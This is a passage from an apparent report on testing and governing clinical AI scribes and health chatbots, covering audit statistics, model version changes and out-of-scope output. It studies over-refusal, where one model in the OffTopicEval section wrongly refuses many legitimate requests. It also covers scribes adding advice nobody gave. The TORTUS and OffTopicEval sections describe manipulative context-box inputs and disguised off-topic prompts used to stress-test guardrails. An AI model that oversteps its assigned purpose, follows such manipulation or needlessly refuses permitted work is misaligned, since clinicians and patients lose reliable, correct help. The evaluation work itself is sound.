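Pooling audit counts across tasks is statistically sound for detecting a fault that the tools share. Suppose auditors normally find four faulty outputs a month in each of three tasks, and the rate doubles in all of them. Chance alone would produce eight or more in a given task about one month in 20, but 24 or more across the three tasks less than one month in 600, so the combined count is much stronger evidence of a fault. However, pooling can hide a fault confined to one task. If the rate doubles in only one task, the expected total rises from 12 to 16, and chance alone would produce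 16 or more about one month in six.

Duke's experience partly supports the approach. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew the documentation conventions could spot the mistake. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that prompt and later for all Scout users. The weakness and its remedy were common to many uses, but clinicians found the problem by examining one task closely, before any affected output reached a patient's chart.

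Local conditions can also cause errors in a general model. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic whose AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, the same prompt produced notes of varying quality on different models. The NHS medication model made errors about British prescribing or care arrangements in 30 patients. Its average score was also lower for patients on 15 or more medicines (0.65) than for those on up to four (0.83). A hospital that begins to treat more patients on many medicines will therefore get worse results from the same model.

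Kellogg and colleagues are right that decline is not inevitable, but they accept that a model may behave differently across populations, which is a reason to keep monitoring the mix of patients. In practice, this means labelling each audited output with its task, capability, clinic and model version, so that staff can combine or separate the counts.

### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

A hospital that cannot see which version of a model its supplier is running can ask the model the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) tested a panel of such questions on ChatGPT 5.4. In each of 190 trials, the model had to choose the harder of two imagined solids. Ten of the solids were real materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five were concepts: life, kindness, silence,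 justice and death. A computer can compare these forced choices directly, which is difficult with free text.

Harada converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing item *i* over item *j* depends on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

On a scale where marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100, life scored 6 and death 87. The model gave the same answer for all 64 repeated pairs. Changing the prompt's language or style made no difference, but a broader change to the task's framing reversed three of 36 comparisons. A model run locally was less consistent and rated a polycarbonate sheet harder than steel.

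The study tested only whether such a panel is feasible. All the ChatGPT trials ran in a single session on 25 March 2026, so Harada did not observe drift over time and does not claim to have. The imagined hardness of death also does not show whether a model responds safely to a bereaved patient.

A fixed set of recorded consultations would be more useful to a hospital, because staff could compare the doses, diagnoses and plans in the resulting notes. They would first need to run each recording through the system several times to learn how much the notes vary when nothing has changed. That variation can be large; in the NHS medication study, only 14% of patients received highly consistent output across ten identical runs.

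## Testing and approving changes of model, prompt or settings

A supplier can change the model behind an AI scribe without the hospital installing anything, because the scribe usually runs on the supplier's servers. Those servers may send the conversation to a larger company's model. If either company makes a change, the scribe's next notes come from a version that nobody at the hospital has tested.

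### How a hospital finds out about a change

The model is only one of the parts that can change. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, delegates at a February 2026 workshop also listed the workflow that controls how a product uses its model, the background information the model receives, and its settings. Changing one part can indirectly affect the others.

Version pinning ties a product to one named version of a model instead of the maker's latest version. It prevents silent replacement of the model, but the supplier can still edit the prompt or templates. It is also temporary, because model makers eventually retire old versions.

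The hospital therefore needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from an American coalition of healthcare organisations and companies, recommends contract terms on product updates and advance notice of changes. It also recommends testing updates in a staging environment (a copy of the system not used for patient care), revalidating the product afterwards and having a rollback procedure. The guide covers ambient scribes that the FDA does not regulate, and it warns that some suppliers use one-sided contracts to shift risk to the hospital. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA also asked for contractual rights over model updates.

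Such a contract should specify notice periods, because "reasonable notice" is too vague. The example hospital group could ask for 30 days' notice of a new model, five days' notice of a new prompt and same-day notice of emergency repairs. It could also ask for early access to the new version and for the old one to stay available for 90 days after the switch. The contract should also require the supplier to pass on any retirement notice it receives from the model's maker.

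A change log records what changed, when, why, who approved it and how it performed in testing. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance system for clinical AI, pairs such logs with "roll-back handles" for returning to an earlier configuration. Staff can use the log and the version labels on audited notes to compare error rates before and after a change.

Some changes will still go unannounced, so the group also needs to run a fixed set of test cases on a schedule. For illustration, it might put 40 recorded consultations through the scribe every night and check 200 doses, allergies and plans against the right answers, finding four errors on an average night. If the errors are independent, an alarm set to go off at 11 or more errors will do so by chance about once a year. An update that doubles the average to eight has an 18% chance of setting off the alarm on the first night and a 76% chance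 within a week.

### What a new version can change

Updates can change behaviour that accuracy tests do not measure. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave medical questions and images to successive generations of models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is no substitute for a doctor, fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

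The study looked at general-purpose models and did not follow one clinical product through its updates, and a missing disclaimer does not make an answer wrong. But if a hospital relies on the model in its patient-facing assistant to add the disclaimer, an update could remove it while accuracy figures stay good. Displaying the disclaimer with ordinary software is safer because a new model cannot remove it.

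A new model may also refuse less. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes NHS England's plan to replace Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its record summariser. The developers expected fewer refusals because the older model was more likely to refuse harmless requests. They recommended testing the new model on notes about overdoses, self-harm and adverse events, and having clinicians review any kind of content that only the new model extracted. Such content may well belong in the summary, but nobody would have checked how the product handles it.

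### Classifying the change

Testing every edit as thoroughly as a new model would take too long, so the hospital has to decide how much testing each change needs. The workshop delegates considered small prompt refinements lower risk and a new version of the underlying model higher risk. They also warned that the technical size of a change does not determine its importance. For example, if a supplier stopped asking clinicians to confirm the output of a skin-cancer triage tool, the risk would change greatly even if the model stayed the same.

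The example group could put three questions to the supplier about each change:

- Does it alter what the product is for or which patients it serves?
- Does it alter what a person checks before the text moves on?
- Can it alter the wording of a dose, diagnosis or plan?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the group reopens the safety case. If only the third answer is yes, the change goes through the release test below. A new button colour requires neither step, although delegates pointed out that even a display change can be dangerous if it shifts a decimal point.

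Small changes also add up. If seven updates each raise the error rate by 10%, the rate nearly doubles (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though each increase may look tolerable on its own. The group should therefore compare each candidate with both the version it originally approved and the one in use. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that a hospital's approval hold only under stated conditions, with a fresh assessment after any material change. It also recommends that someone outside the team that runs the product, such as a clinical safety office, be able to trigger a review.

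### Comparing two versions on the same cases

In a paired comparison, staff run the old and new versions on the same cases. This removes the risk that one version looks better because it received easier consultations. The reviewers should not know which version wrote which note.

Suppose the group tests both versions on the same 1,000 recorded consultations, again with illustrative figures. The old version produces 10 faulty notes and the new one 20. Both versions fail on six of the consultations, so those six do not help the group choose between them. The old version alone fails on four others, and the new version alone fails on 14. If the versions were equally good, each of these 18 cases would be like a coin toss, and 14 or more would go against the new version only 1.5% of the time. If the group had used different consultations for each version, totals of 10 and 20 would be weaker evidence,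 because chance alone would produce a result at least this bad for the new version about 5% of the time.

Reading the 18 cases is as important as counting them, because versions with equal totals can differ in how serious their errors are. Staff should also run the old version twice on the same recordings to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

A small test that finds no significant difference between versions is weak evidence that the new one is safe. In 100 consultations, the group would expect one faulty note from the old version and two from a version twice as bad, a difference too small for any statistical method to detect reliably. The group should therefore decide in advance how much worse a new version may be, and test enough cases to rule out a larger decline. The supplier should not see the test cases, since it could tune the product to them.

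### The rule of three

Serious errors are too rare for most comparisons to detect, so a test will often find none at all. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with such a result. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

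because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With no serious error in 100 cases, the rate could still be as high as 3%. It takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error to put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the reviewers find one serious error, they need about 4,750 cases to establish the same limit.

At the group's volume, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one serious error a day in the drafts. The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble ordinary work and that reviewers notice every serious error. If a model judge checks the drafts and catches only 80% of serious errors, the group needs 3,750 cases.

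Its auditors read 200 notes a week, so 3,000 would take them 15 weeks. No hospital can do that for every update. Hospitals that use the same version could pool their results, or the supplier could run the large test and share its methods and the errors it found. Hospitals could then spend their time testing on local patients and for known hazards.

### Subgroups, known hazards and live use

Finding no serious errors in the test set as a whole is weak evidence about small groups of patients. If a tenth of consultations go through an interpreter, a random set of 3,000 includes about 300 of them, and finding no serious errors in those 300 only puts their serious error rate below 1%. The test set should therefore include extra cases from groups in which a failure is likely or would be particularly harmful.

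The other cases to add come from the risk register. For the wrong-dose hazard, staff can record consultations in which a doctor says "one milligram" against background noise, corrects a dose halfway through or mentions a drug the patient has stopped taking. For overreach, they can use the case in which the scribe wrote "likely angina" for a patient with chest tightness. A single failure on such a case should stop the release until someone has explained it, whatever the average score.

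If the new version passes, the group runs it in shadow, which means it processes live consultations alongside the old version but clinicians see only the old version's notes. This can reveal problems that prepared cases miss, such as those caused by unusually long appointments or a faulty connection to the record. The scribe company TORTUS used shadow runs to test two safety mechanisms that had both worked in prepared tests. One had no significant effect in real use, because it was designed to block manipulative instructions and real users hardly ever typed any (MHRA). A shadow run cannot show how clinicians will react to the new drafts, since nobody reads them during a consultation.

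The group then releases the version at a few clinics, which limits how many patients a missed fault can affect. These should include a clinic where many consultations use an interpreter, not only clinics that volunteer. Staff compare error rates with those at clinics still using the old version, and tell clinicians what has changed so that they know what to look for.

Rollback works only if the old version still exists, connects to the patient record and someone has the authority to restore it. The group should practise rolling back before the release. Workshop delegates noted that a hospital may have to return to an older model, switch to a different AI product or stop using AI altogether. Returning to typed notes is harder if clinics have shortened appointments because the scribe saves time.

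### Predetermined change control plans

A significant change to a regulated device may require a new assessment by the regulator or a certifying body, as well as the hospital's approval. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid repeated assessments for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them and what effects they may have. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes within the plan's limits without a new application. Delegates at the MHRA workshop agreed that such plans should not cover changes to the intended purpose or changes that move the device into a higher risk class.

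The United States has gone furthest. The FDA first issued final guidance on 4 December 2024, according to the reference list of *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), and the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance covers all the main routes to market but is not binding.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges, even though a manufacturer may use one to decide whether an update is an improvement. The paper cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges, 13 of which involved no validation by human experts. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation whenever a judge has selected the update. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine,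 but does not settle what evidence is needed for an update selected by a judge.

In the UK, the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 contain the first formal provisions for these plans. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) still described the plans in July as part of upcoming changes. The provisions would apply only to products that need certification from an Approved Body, an independent organisation that assesses higher-risk devices. They would not cover Class I devices or scribes that are not medical devices. Most hospitals will therefore have to agree a change plan for their scribe through the contract.

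European Union device law has no equivalent. Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts documented, predetermined changes from a new conformity assessment under that Act, but manufacturers must still satisfy the device rules. The Act's high-risk rules also do not yet apply to medical devices.

### NHS England's Safe Summarisation

NHS England tried out a change plan on Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital stays. The tool extracts word-for-word quotations from a patient's notes, then turns them into a summary in four sections: the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. A clinician can accept each section, edit it or have someone rewrite it. The change plan covers four kinds of change.

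| Kind of change | Examples in the plan | What NHS England did |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new model for extracting quotations, summarising or judging | Replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Prompt | New terminology, added context, stricter guardrail wording | Told the model to write as a senior consultant or as an administrative assistant |
| Reference data | New guidance or definitions for the model to consult | Added information about an invented disease |
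| Monitoring | New quality measures, more or less human oversight during tests | Did not complete the planned test |

Each kind of change has its own triggers, required evidence and human sign-off. When staff propose a change, the system flags the quality measures it could affect, such as groundedness, completeness and the rate of hallucinations, and blocks the change if any of them misses its threshold. Routine monitoring uses the same measures, so a worse result in daily use can also prompt a change or halt a planned one.

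For the new model, NHS England set these conditions in advance:

- no measure significantly worse,
- significantly better groundedness and completeness,
- no safety concern in a brief clinical review,
- user feedback no worse than before, and
- no increase in risk under ISO 14971.

A separate check tests whether the summary answers 49 questions that clinicians wrote, such as whether the patient has any allergies. A model answers each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how closely the two answers match. A score above 0.7 counts as a strong match, and any result below 0.4 is sent to a person. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the score is zero.

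A new model counts as a major or minor change depending on whether it belongs to the same family as the old one and whether it reasons differently. NHS England's developers compared the two models on factors such as their training, tendency to answer, use of long documents and depth of reasoning. They rated each difference as low, in need of monitoring, or large enough to require validating the product again. No difference required new validation, but several needed monitoring, and the developers decided to keep the reasoning setting constant. The workshop delegates were stricter and thought that switching to a different model version would fall outside a change plan in most cases.

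The new model's summaries were more complete and concise but less readable, and the other measures did not change significantly. The new model failed the conditions set in advance on two counts, because readability got worse and groundedness did not improve. But groundedness had almost no room to improve, since it stayed at the maximum when the team ran the same notes through the summariser 500 times. The judge scored readability for a reader without medical training, although the tool's main users include clinicians. A sensible gate would require groundedness not to fall and measure readability with the people who read the summaries.

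The comparison has weaknesses. The judge, Claude 3.7, had also written the old summaries, and nobody had calibrated it against clinicians. Its completeness scores varied widely across the 500 runs. The team used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the overall distributions of two sets of scores and ignores which summaries came from the same notes, so the analysis lost the advantage of a paired comparison.

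Small prompt edits had measurable effects. Adding a few sentences that told the model to write as a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, while telling it to write as an administrative assistant made them more readable. The developers advise changing only one type of instruction at a time so that staff can see what each change does.

The invented disease showed that the judge could miss problems. None of the measures changed when the disease first appeared in the notes, because the summariser could infer enough from the surrounding text and the judge had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context, and it recovered when they supplied an explanation of the disease. Using a judge from another company may not solve this problem, since *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical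 AI* cites early evidence that judges from different model families make some of the same errors.

All these tests used synthetic notes. The team did not measure error severity or differences between patient groups. It scored each summary as a whole, although it cites research in which errors clustered in the assessment and plan sections. The exercise shows that a hospital system can run a change plan with logs, gates and rollback. MHRA's case study report presents the framework as plausible but not proven in live conditions.

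### AEGIS: four decisions and a separate alarm

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses fixed rules to make release decisions about models that a manufacturer retrains on new data. It assesses separately whether the new model is fit for release and whether the old one is still safe to use. A hospital can easily overlook the old model's safety while testing its replacement.

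The researchers tried it on a sepsis model through 11 rounds of training and assessment. They tested every candidate on the same 4,067 patients, whose data they never used for training. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how far 34 features of the incoming patients' data had changed. The system checks the rules in the order below and stops at the first that applies.

| Decision on the new model | Rule in the sepsis test | What happened |
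|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Corrupted data cut sensitivity to 0.428 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723 | Mixed-in data from another hospital lowered sensitivity to 0.702 |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score of 0.30 to 0.70 | Patients from another hospital produced a score of 0.412 |
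| Approve | None of the above | Eight of the 11 rounds |

The alarm goes off if the model already in use performs too poorly on new data or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. It went off twice, once when a replacement was also rejected. That combination is the most dangerous because the model in use is at risk and there is no safe replacement.

The approval that came with the other alarm deserves more suspicion. The candidate's sensitivity was 0.697, lower than the 0.702 at which the previous candidate had gone to clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that without the alarm channel, their rules would have sent this one to clinicians too. They argue that a risk to the old model strengthens the case for releasing the new one. But the new model had passed on the fixed test patients, while the old one had failed on a batch of distorted data, so the results do not show that the new model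 would handle such data any better. A hospital that adopts the scheme should keep the comparison with the reference in force during an alarm.

The researchers designed the scenarios in the last five sepsis rounds to trigger particular decisions, so those rounds show that the rules work as written. A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. At the 0.30 threshold, the system detected none of these shifts with batches of 100 patients, 11% with batches of 200 and all with batches of 500. It gave no false alarms in 100 same-hospital batches of each size. If those batches were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3% by the rule of three.

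The second trial used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. It was scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The system approved five of 12 retrained models and rejected the last five because they scored below the most recently approved one. The first one rejected scored 0.723, compared with 0.742 for the approved model. The researchers found that allowing a drop of slightly more than 0.019 would have turned all five rejections into approvals, partly because each newly approved model would have set a lower score for the next to be compared with. They describe their thresholds as illustrative.

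AEGIS does not detect concept drift, and neither trial involved a language model or live care. A hospital could apply the same order of rules and the separate alarm to an AI scribe, but measure faulty notes instead of sensitivity.

### Does strict control keep worse models in use?

Manufacturers and some of the workshop's delegates object that slow approval can harm patients. For instance, the cancer-testing product PANProfiler improved between versions 1.0 and 1.1 without a change to its purpose or risk class. Its makers argued that unclear rules lead companies to submit even such limited updates for full reassessment, which delays the benefit. A hospital that refused the second version of the Epic sepsis model would also have kept using a worse version.

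Suppose an update to the example scribe would halve its error rate from 1% to 0.5%. On each day of testing, the old version then produces five faulty drafts that the new one would have avoided, or 70 over two weeks. If the update would instead double the error rate and the group releases it untested, the scribe produces around 360 extra faulty drafts before the weekly chart raises an alarm.

If every update is one or the other and the test always tells them apart, two weeks of testing is worthwhile when more than about one update in six is bad, and three days when more than one in 25 is. Nobody has published enough comparisons of successive versions to show how often updates to clinical language models make things worse. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, but a small chance of a fatal error would justify more testing.

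The objection is therefore strong when a corrected prompt would need months of reassessment, but weak when a hospital has its recordings, right answers and reviewers ready and can test the change in a few days. Regulators' change plans also rely on preparing in advance, since the evidence is debated before the update exists. Some delegates at the workshop wanted regulators to oversee most changes, while others thought that even significant ones could go through a lighter process.

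Urgent repairs need a separate procedure. If the version in use is giving doses ten times too high, the group can return to the previous version or to typed notes the same day, then test the correction at the normal pace. It should not leave the faulty version running during the two weeks of testing.

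## Finding and limiting output or actions beyond the intended purpose

A version that passes every release test can still do things the hospital didn't buy it for. This overreach happens in four ways, and the evidence of each is in a different place.

- The model adds content unprompted, such as advice that the doctor never gave. Staff can run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the drafts.
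- A user asks for more than the product is for. Staff can review typed instructions and note templates.
- Harmless features combine into a medical function. No single output need look wrong, so staff have to review all the features together.
- An agent takes an action that nobody authorised. Staff can check the log of the tools it used.

### How TORTUS measured out-of-scope output

The most detailed figures on unprompted additions come from the scribe company TORTUS, which wrote its own case study for the AI Airlock. TORTUS's product lets clinicians type extra information into a "context box", such as an examination finding that nobody said aloud. Before this text reaches the model, the Context Guardrail screens it for attempts to manipulate the model and for requests such as a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Once the model has drafted the note, a second mechanism, the Shell, compares the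 draft with the transcript and the typed context. It removes or rewrites anything they do not support, then checks each rewritten passage against the evidence again.

The case study, which the MHRA published in July 2026, measured out-of-scope output in four steps:

1. Software splits the note into short passages and looks for support for each one in the transcript.
2. A model judge, GPT-5.2, receives each unsupported passage along with the full note, the transcript and any typed context.
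3. The judge answers three yes-or-no questions. Would the passage lead to a new or different diagnosis? Would it lead someone to start, stop or change a medicine? Could it plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way?
4. A single "yes" for a single passage makes the whole note count as out of scope.

TORTUS calls the result "drift" from the intended purpose, although the term here does not mean change over time. The judge's instructions are to assume that no clinician corrects the passage, so the figures apply to drafts, not signed notes.

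One flagged passage advised the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, which nobody had said in the consultation. Another recorded that the patient had not been exposed to asbestos at work. According to the judge, this could make a doctor less likely to consider an occupational lung disease.

### What the two guardrails did

TORTUS tested both mechanisms on prepared consultations and in shadow runs on live ones. For the prepared consultations, staff filled every context box with text they had written to change the model's behaviour, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. The table gives the share of notes with at least one out-of-scope passage.

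| Shell | Context Guardrail | Prepared consultations | Live consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 56% | 39% |
| Off | On | 42% | 30% |
| On | Off | 13% | 17% |
| On | On | 10% | 20% |

The MHRA reports that out-of-scope output fell from about 39% of real notes to 20% with guardrails active, and also that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in live use. These findings are compatible because the first compares using neither the Shell nor the Context Guardrail with using both. The Shell alone reduced the rate to 17%, and the difference between 17% and 20% could be due to chance in the 580 live consultations that TORTUS analysed.

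The 30% rate is harder to explain. If the Context Guardrail alone had cut the rate from 39% to 30%, that would be a large effect in a sample of this size. TORTUS tested significance on a different measure, the share of out-of-scope passages in each note, which hardly changed (2.9% without the Guardrail and 2.8% with it).

The 30% may simply be a misprint. The case study gives a standard deviation beside each rate, and for a yes-or-no measure this depends only on the rate *p*:

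standard deviation = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ).

A rate of 30% gives a standard deviation of 0.46, but the printed value is 0.49, which fits a rate of around 39%. The other seven rates in the table match their standard deviations. If the true figure is close to 39%, all the published results indicate that the Shell produced the effect and the Context Guardrail made no measurable difference.

The Context Guardrail was rarely needed in live use. Clinicians typed something into the context box in only 15% of consultations, and they rarely used it to manipulate the system. Notes with typed context had fewer out-of-scope passages than notes without it, probably because the typed facts gave the model more evidence.

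The Guardrail may still be useful, because the live test was too small to assess protection against rare misuse. Only 87 of the 580 consultations included typed context. If one in 100 such entries contained a request for a diagnosis, there would be a 42% chance that none of the 87 did. At the same illustrative rates, the example hospital group would have 150 entries a day and more than 500 requests for a diagnosis a year. The group should judge this kind of guardrail by reading what it blocks, and keep it if it seldom blocks legitimate text.

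### How much of the 39% was overreach

The judge seems to have counted almost every unsupported passage as out of scope. In the live tests without guardrails, 3.0% of passages lacked support and 2.9% counted as out of scope, although the two figures come from samples of different sizes. The measure is therefore close to a count of all unsupported statements, and the 39% does not mean that four in ten notes contained an invented diagnosis.

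TORTUS breaks down out-of-scope passages by type only for the prepared consultations. With both mechanisms on, 0.3% of notes had an out-of-scope passage about a diagnosis, 1% had one about a prescription and 12% had one of another kind. The 12% figure cannot be right if only 10% of the same notes had any out-of-scope passage, but "other" is clearly the largest category. That category includes advice that nobody gave, which is overreach. The false statement about asbestos is better described as a hallucination, because recording a patient's work history is part of a scribe's job.

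The measure can also miss overreach. For example, a patient might mention chest tightness, a smoking habit and a father who died of a heart attack, and the scribe might group the three under the heading "Cardiac red flags". The transcript supports every fact, so none reaches the judge, even though the product has made a clinical assessment. According to the introduction to the case studies, deliberately designing a product to prioritise information in this way may indicate a wider intended purpose.

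The Shell's good result also needs some caution. The Shell removes statements that lack support in the source, which is also what the measure counts, so the test favours it by design. TORTUS did not report whether the Shell also removed true statements, or how often clinicians agreed with the judge. Still, the Shell cut the share of unsupported passages in live notes from 3.0% to 1.0%, which is useful whatever those passages are called.

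The example group needs a narrower measure for its risk register, where the hazard is a diagnosis, test or treatment that nobody mentioned. Its output classifier could ask these questions about each sentence:

- Does it contain a diagnosis, a test, a treatment or advice to the patient?
- If so, did anyone say it in the consultation?
- Does it rank, group or label the patient's symptoms in a way that nobody in the room did?

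The note goes to a reviewer if the answer to the middle question is "no" or the answer to the last one is "yes". The group should count invented facts separately, because better microphones may reduce them but will not stop a model from offering advice.

Reviewers also need access to the source transcript before it is deleted. TORTUS can send notes that fail its quality checks to a separate store, where a designated clinical administrator can compare them with the transcript. The store deletes each case after review, or after 14 days at most. A hospital with a similar arrangement needs someone to read the flagged notes every week and record the type of each error before the text is deleted.

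### Instructions and templates that ask for too much

Users can unintentionally cause overreach by how they word an instruction. NHS England expects suppliers to describe the guardrails that reduce the risk of users telling the product to suggest diagnoses or identify what the consultation left out.

A template can do more damage than a typed instruction because it affects every note that uses it. TORTUS has hundreds of template types because users and services can customise them. Suppose a clinic adds the heading "Recommended next steps" to a template used for 60 notes a day, and the doctor says nothing about next steps in a tenth of those consultations. If the model fills in that section anyway, six notes a day will contain recommendations the doctor didn't make, and nobody will have typed anything that an input guardrail would catch.

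Before the example group approves a template, staff can test for this by running the template on a recorded consultation in which nobody mentioned anything that belongs under the heading. The correct output is a blank or "not discussed". Staff can also search existing templates for headings such as "Impression", "Differential diagnosis" and "Plan", starting with the templates that clinicians use most.

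Locking every template would prevent such additions, but a physiotherapist and a cardiologist need different notes. A reasonable compromise is to let clinicians change the order, length and style while the clinical safety officer approves new headings. The output still needs to be checked when templates are narrow, because a model can put a suggestion under any heading.

### Whether a model keeps to its assigned task

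Many suppliers limit a general model by giving it a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that describes its job and what it must refuse. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works, using system prompts written for 21 assistants, including one for medical scheduling. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, allowed and forbidden requests, a standard refusal and examples of good answers.

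They then gave each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions outside it. They also used another model to disguise each exam question as part of the assistant's job. For example, a scheduling assistant might receive a mathematics problem reworded as a question about appointments. Across the models, the assistants failed to refuse 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 71% of the disguised ones.

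The overall score is the harmonic mean of two rates, a kind of average that stays low if either rate is low:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*),

where *A* is the share of proper questions that the assistant accepts and *R* is the share of off-topic questions that it refuses, averaged over plain and disguised ones. The table shows three of the 20 models, all tested in English.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
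|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

Mistral and Qwen have almost the same score but would behave very differently in a clinic, where most requests are legitimate. Suppose staff make 1,000 requests, ten of which are disguised attempts to go beyond the product's purpose. At these rates, Mistral would answer two of the ten but wrongly refuse 266 of the other 990. Qwen would answer seven of the ten and wrongly refuse nine of the 990. Staff would soon give up on Mistral, so a hospital should look at both rates rather than the combined score.

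Lei and colleagues found that prompts directing the model back to its instructions raised Llama's refusals by 41%, and prompts directing it back to the question produced gains of up to 23%. Such prompts are easy to add, but they rely on the model that overstepped the limit to enforce it.

The off-topic answers in this test are also easier to recognize than clinical overreach. A scribe that answers a history exam question has plainly left its task, but an unrequested "likely angina" in a cardiology note looks as if it belongs there. Lei and colleagues treat harmless off-topic answers as a sign that an assistant's limits are failing more generally. That is plausible, but the exam questions do not measure how often a scribe gives unrequested medical advice.

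*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman et al., 2025) tested medical advice directly and found that the general models GPT-4 and Llama-3 readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device, in a range of scenarios. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both studies, so neither study gives an error rate for a product a hospital might buy today, although Lei and colleagues do show examples of ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 leaving their assigned tasks. The hospital can test its own product with 50 legitimate requests and 50 disguised ones, and repeat the test at every version change.

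### Numan's health coach and the combination of harmless features

Numan is a digital healthcare company whose weight-loss programme can include obesity medication. Patients in the programme can use its app to chat with an AI health coach called Nu, which Numan presents as a wellbeing product, not a medical device. For the Airlock, the company described four stages of development and gave its own view of the legal status of each.

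| Stage | What Nu uses | Example of its output | Status expected by Numan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The conversation only | A short daily walk can help wellbeing | Not a device |
| 2 | Weight, steps, sleep and diet | Your steps have been more consistent this week | Not a device |
| 3 | Blood tests and blood pressure, after a clinician's review | Your HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar) rose slightly; moving after meals may help | Class I device |
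| 4 | All of these and a memory of past conversations | You told me you have hypertension, so here is a gentle workout | Class IIa device |

Together, the additions produce a coach that interprets a patient's test results in light of their medical history and adjusts its advice over time. Each addition seems minor on its own, since many apps count steps, patients can already see their blood results, and remembering a conversation is a convenience. Workshop participants saw the move to personal interpretation of clinical data as the most sensitive step. They disagreed about whether long-term memory was still personalisation or had begun to resemble disease monitoring.

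Whether an output counts as medical can depend on the patient and the wording. In MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates considered advice to walk 10,000 steps a day. Most people would call that lifestyle advice, but delegates felt it could count as medical advice for patients on obesity medication. They also found blood results hard to classify. Telling users that their iron is low seems informative, but telling them that they are anaemic sounds like a diagnosis, and suggesting iron supplements makes either statement more medical.

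Numan's workshop materials also show how easily a company can overlook a combination. In its list of risks for Stage 4, Numan rates advice that changes because of a remembered condition as a "very high" risk and proposes to block it. Yet the hypertension example in the table, which is one of Numan's sample outputs for the same stage, is advice that the planned control should stop.

Numan's proposed controls are sensible. It would limit the memory to preferences and non-clinical facts, and test what happens when a user says "I have diabetes". Ordinary software would do all the calculations and identify trends, and the language model would only put the results into words. Advice that depends on a medical condition would go to a clinician.

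The company also has a classifier called Aegis, which checks Nu's messages against the criteria its clinicians and health coaches use to review conversations. Aegis currently checks messages after Nu has sent them, so it can find overreach but cannot stop the patient from reading it. At Stage 4, it would check messages before Nu sends them.

All this evidence comes from a workshop discussion. Stages 3 and 4 were hypothetical, a technical fault prevented a live demonstration of the prototype, and the participants did not have time to discuss Aegis. The workshop therefore shows where informed people become uneasy, but not how often Nu oversteps its purpose or whether the controls work.

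The MHRA concludes that periodically reviewing how features interact is more reliable than reviewing each addition, but acknowledges that it has yet to clarify what an effective review involves. Testing every combination separately soon becomes impractical, because four features can combine in 11 ways (six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four) and six features in 57. It is easier to switch on every feature that patients or staff will have and test the whole product with realistic cases.

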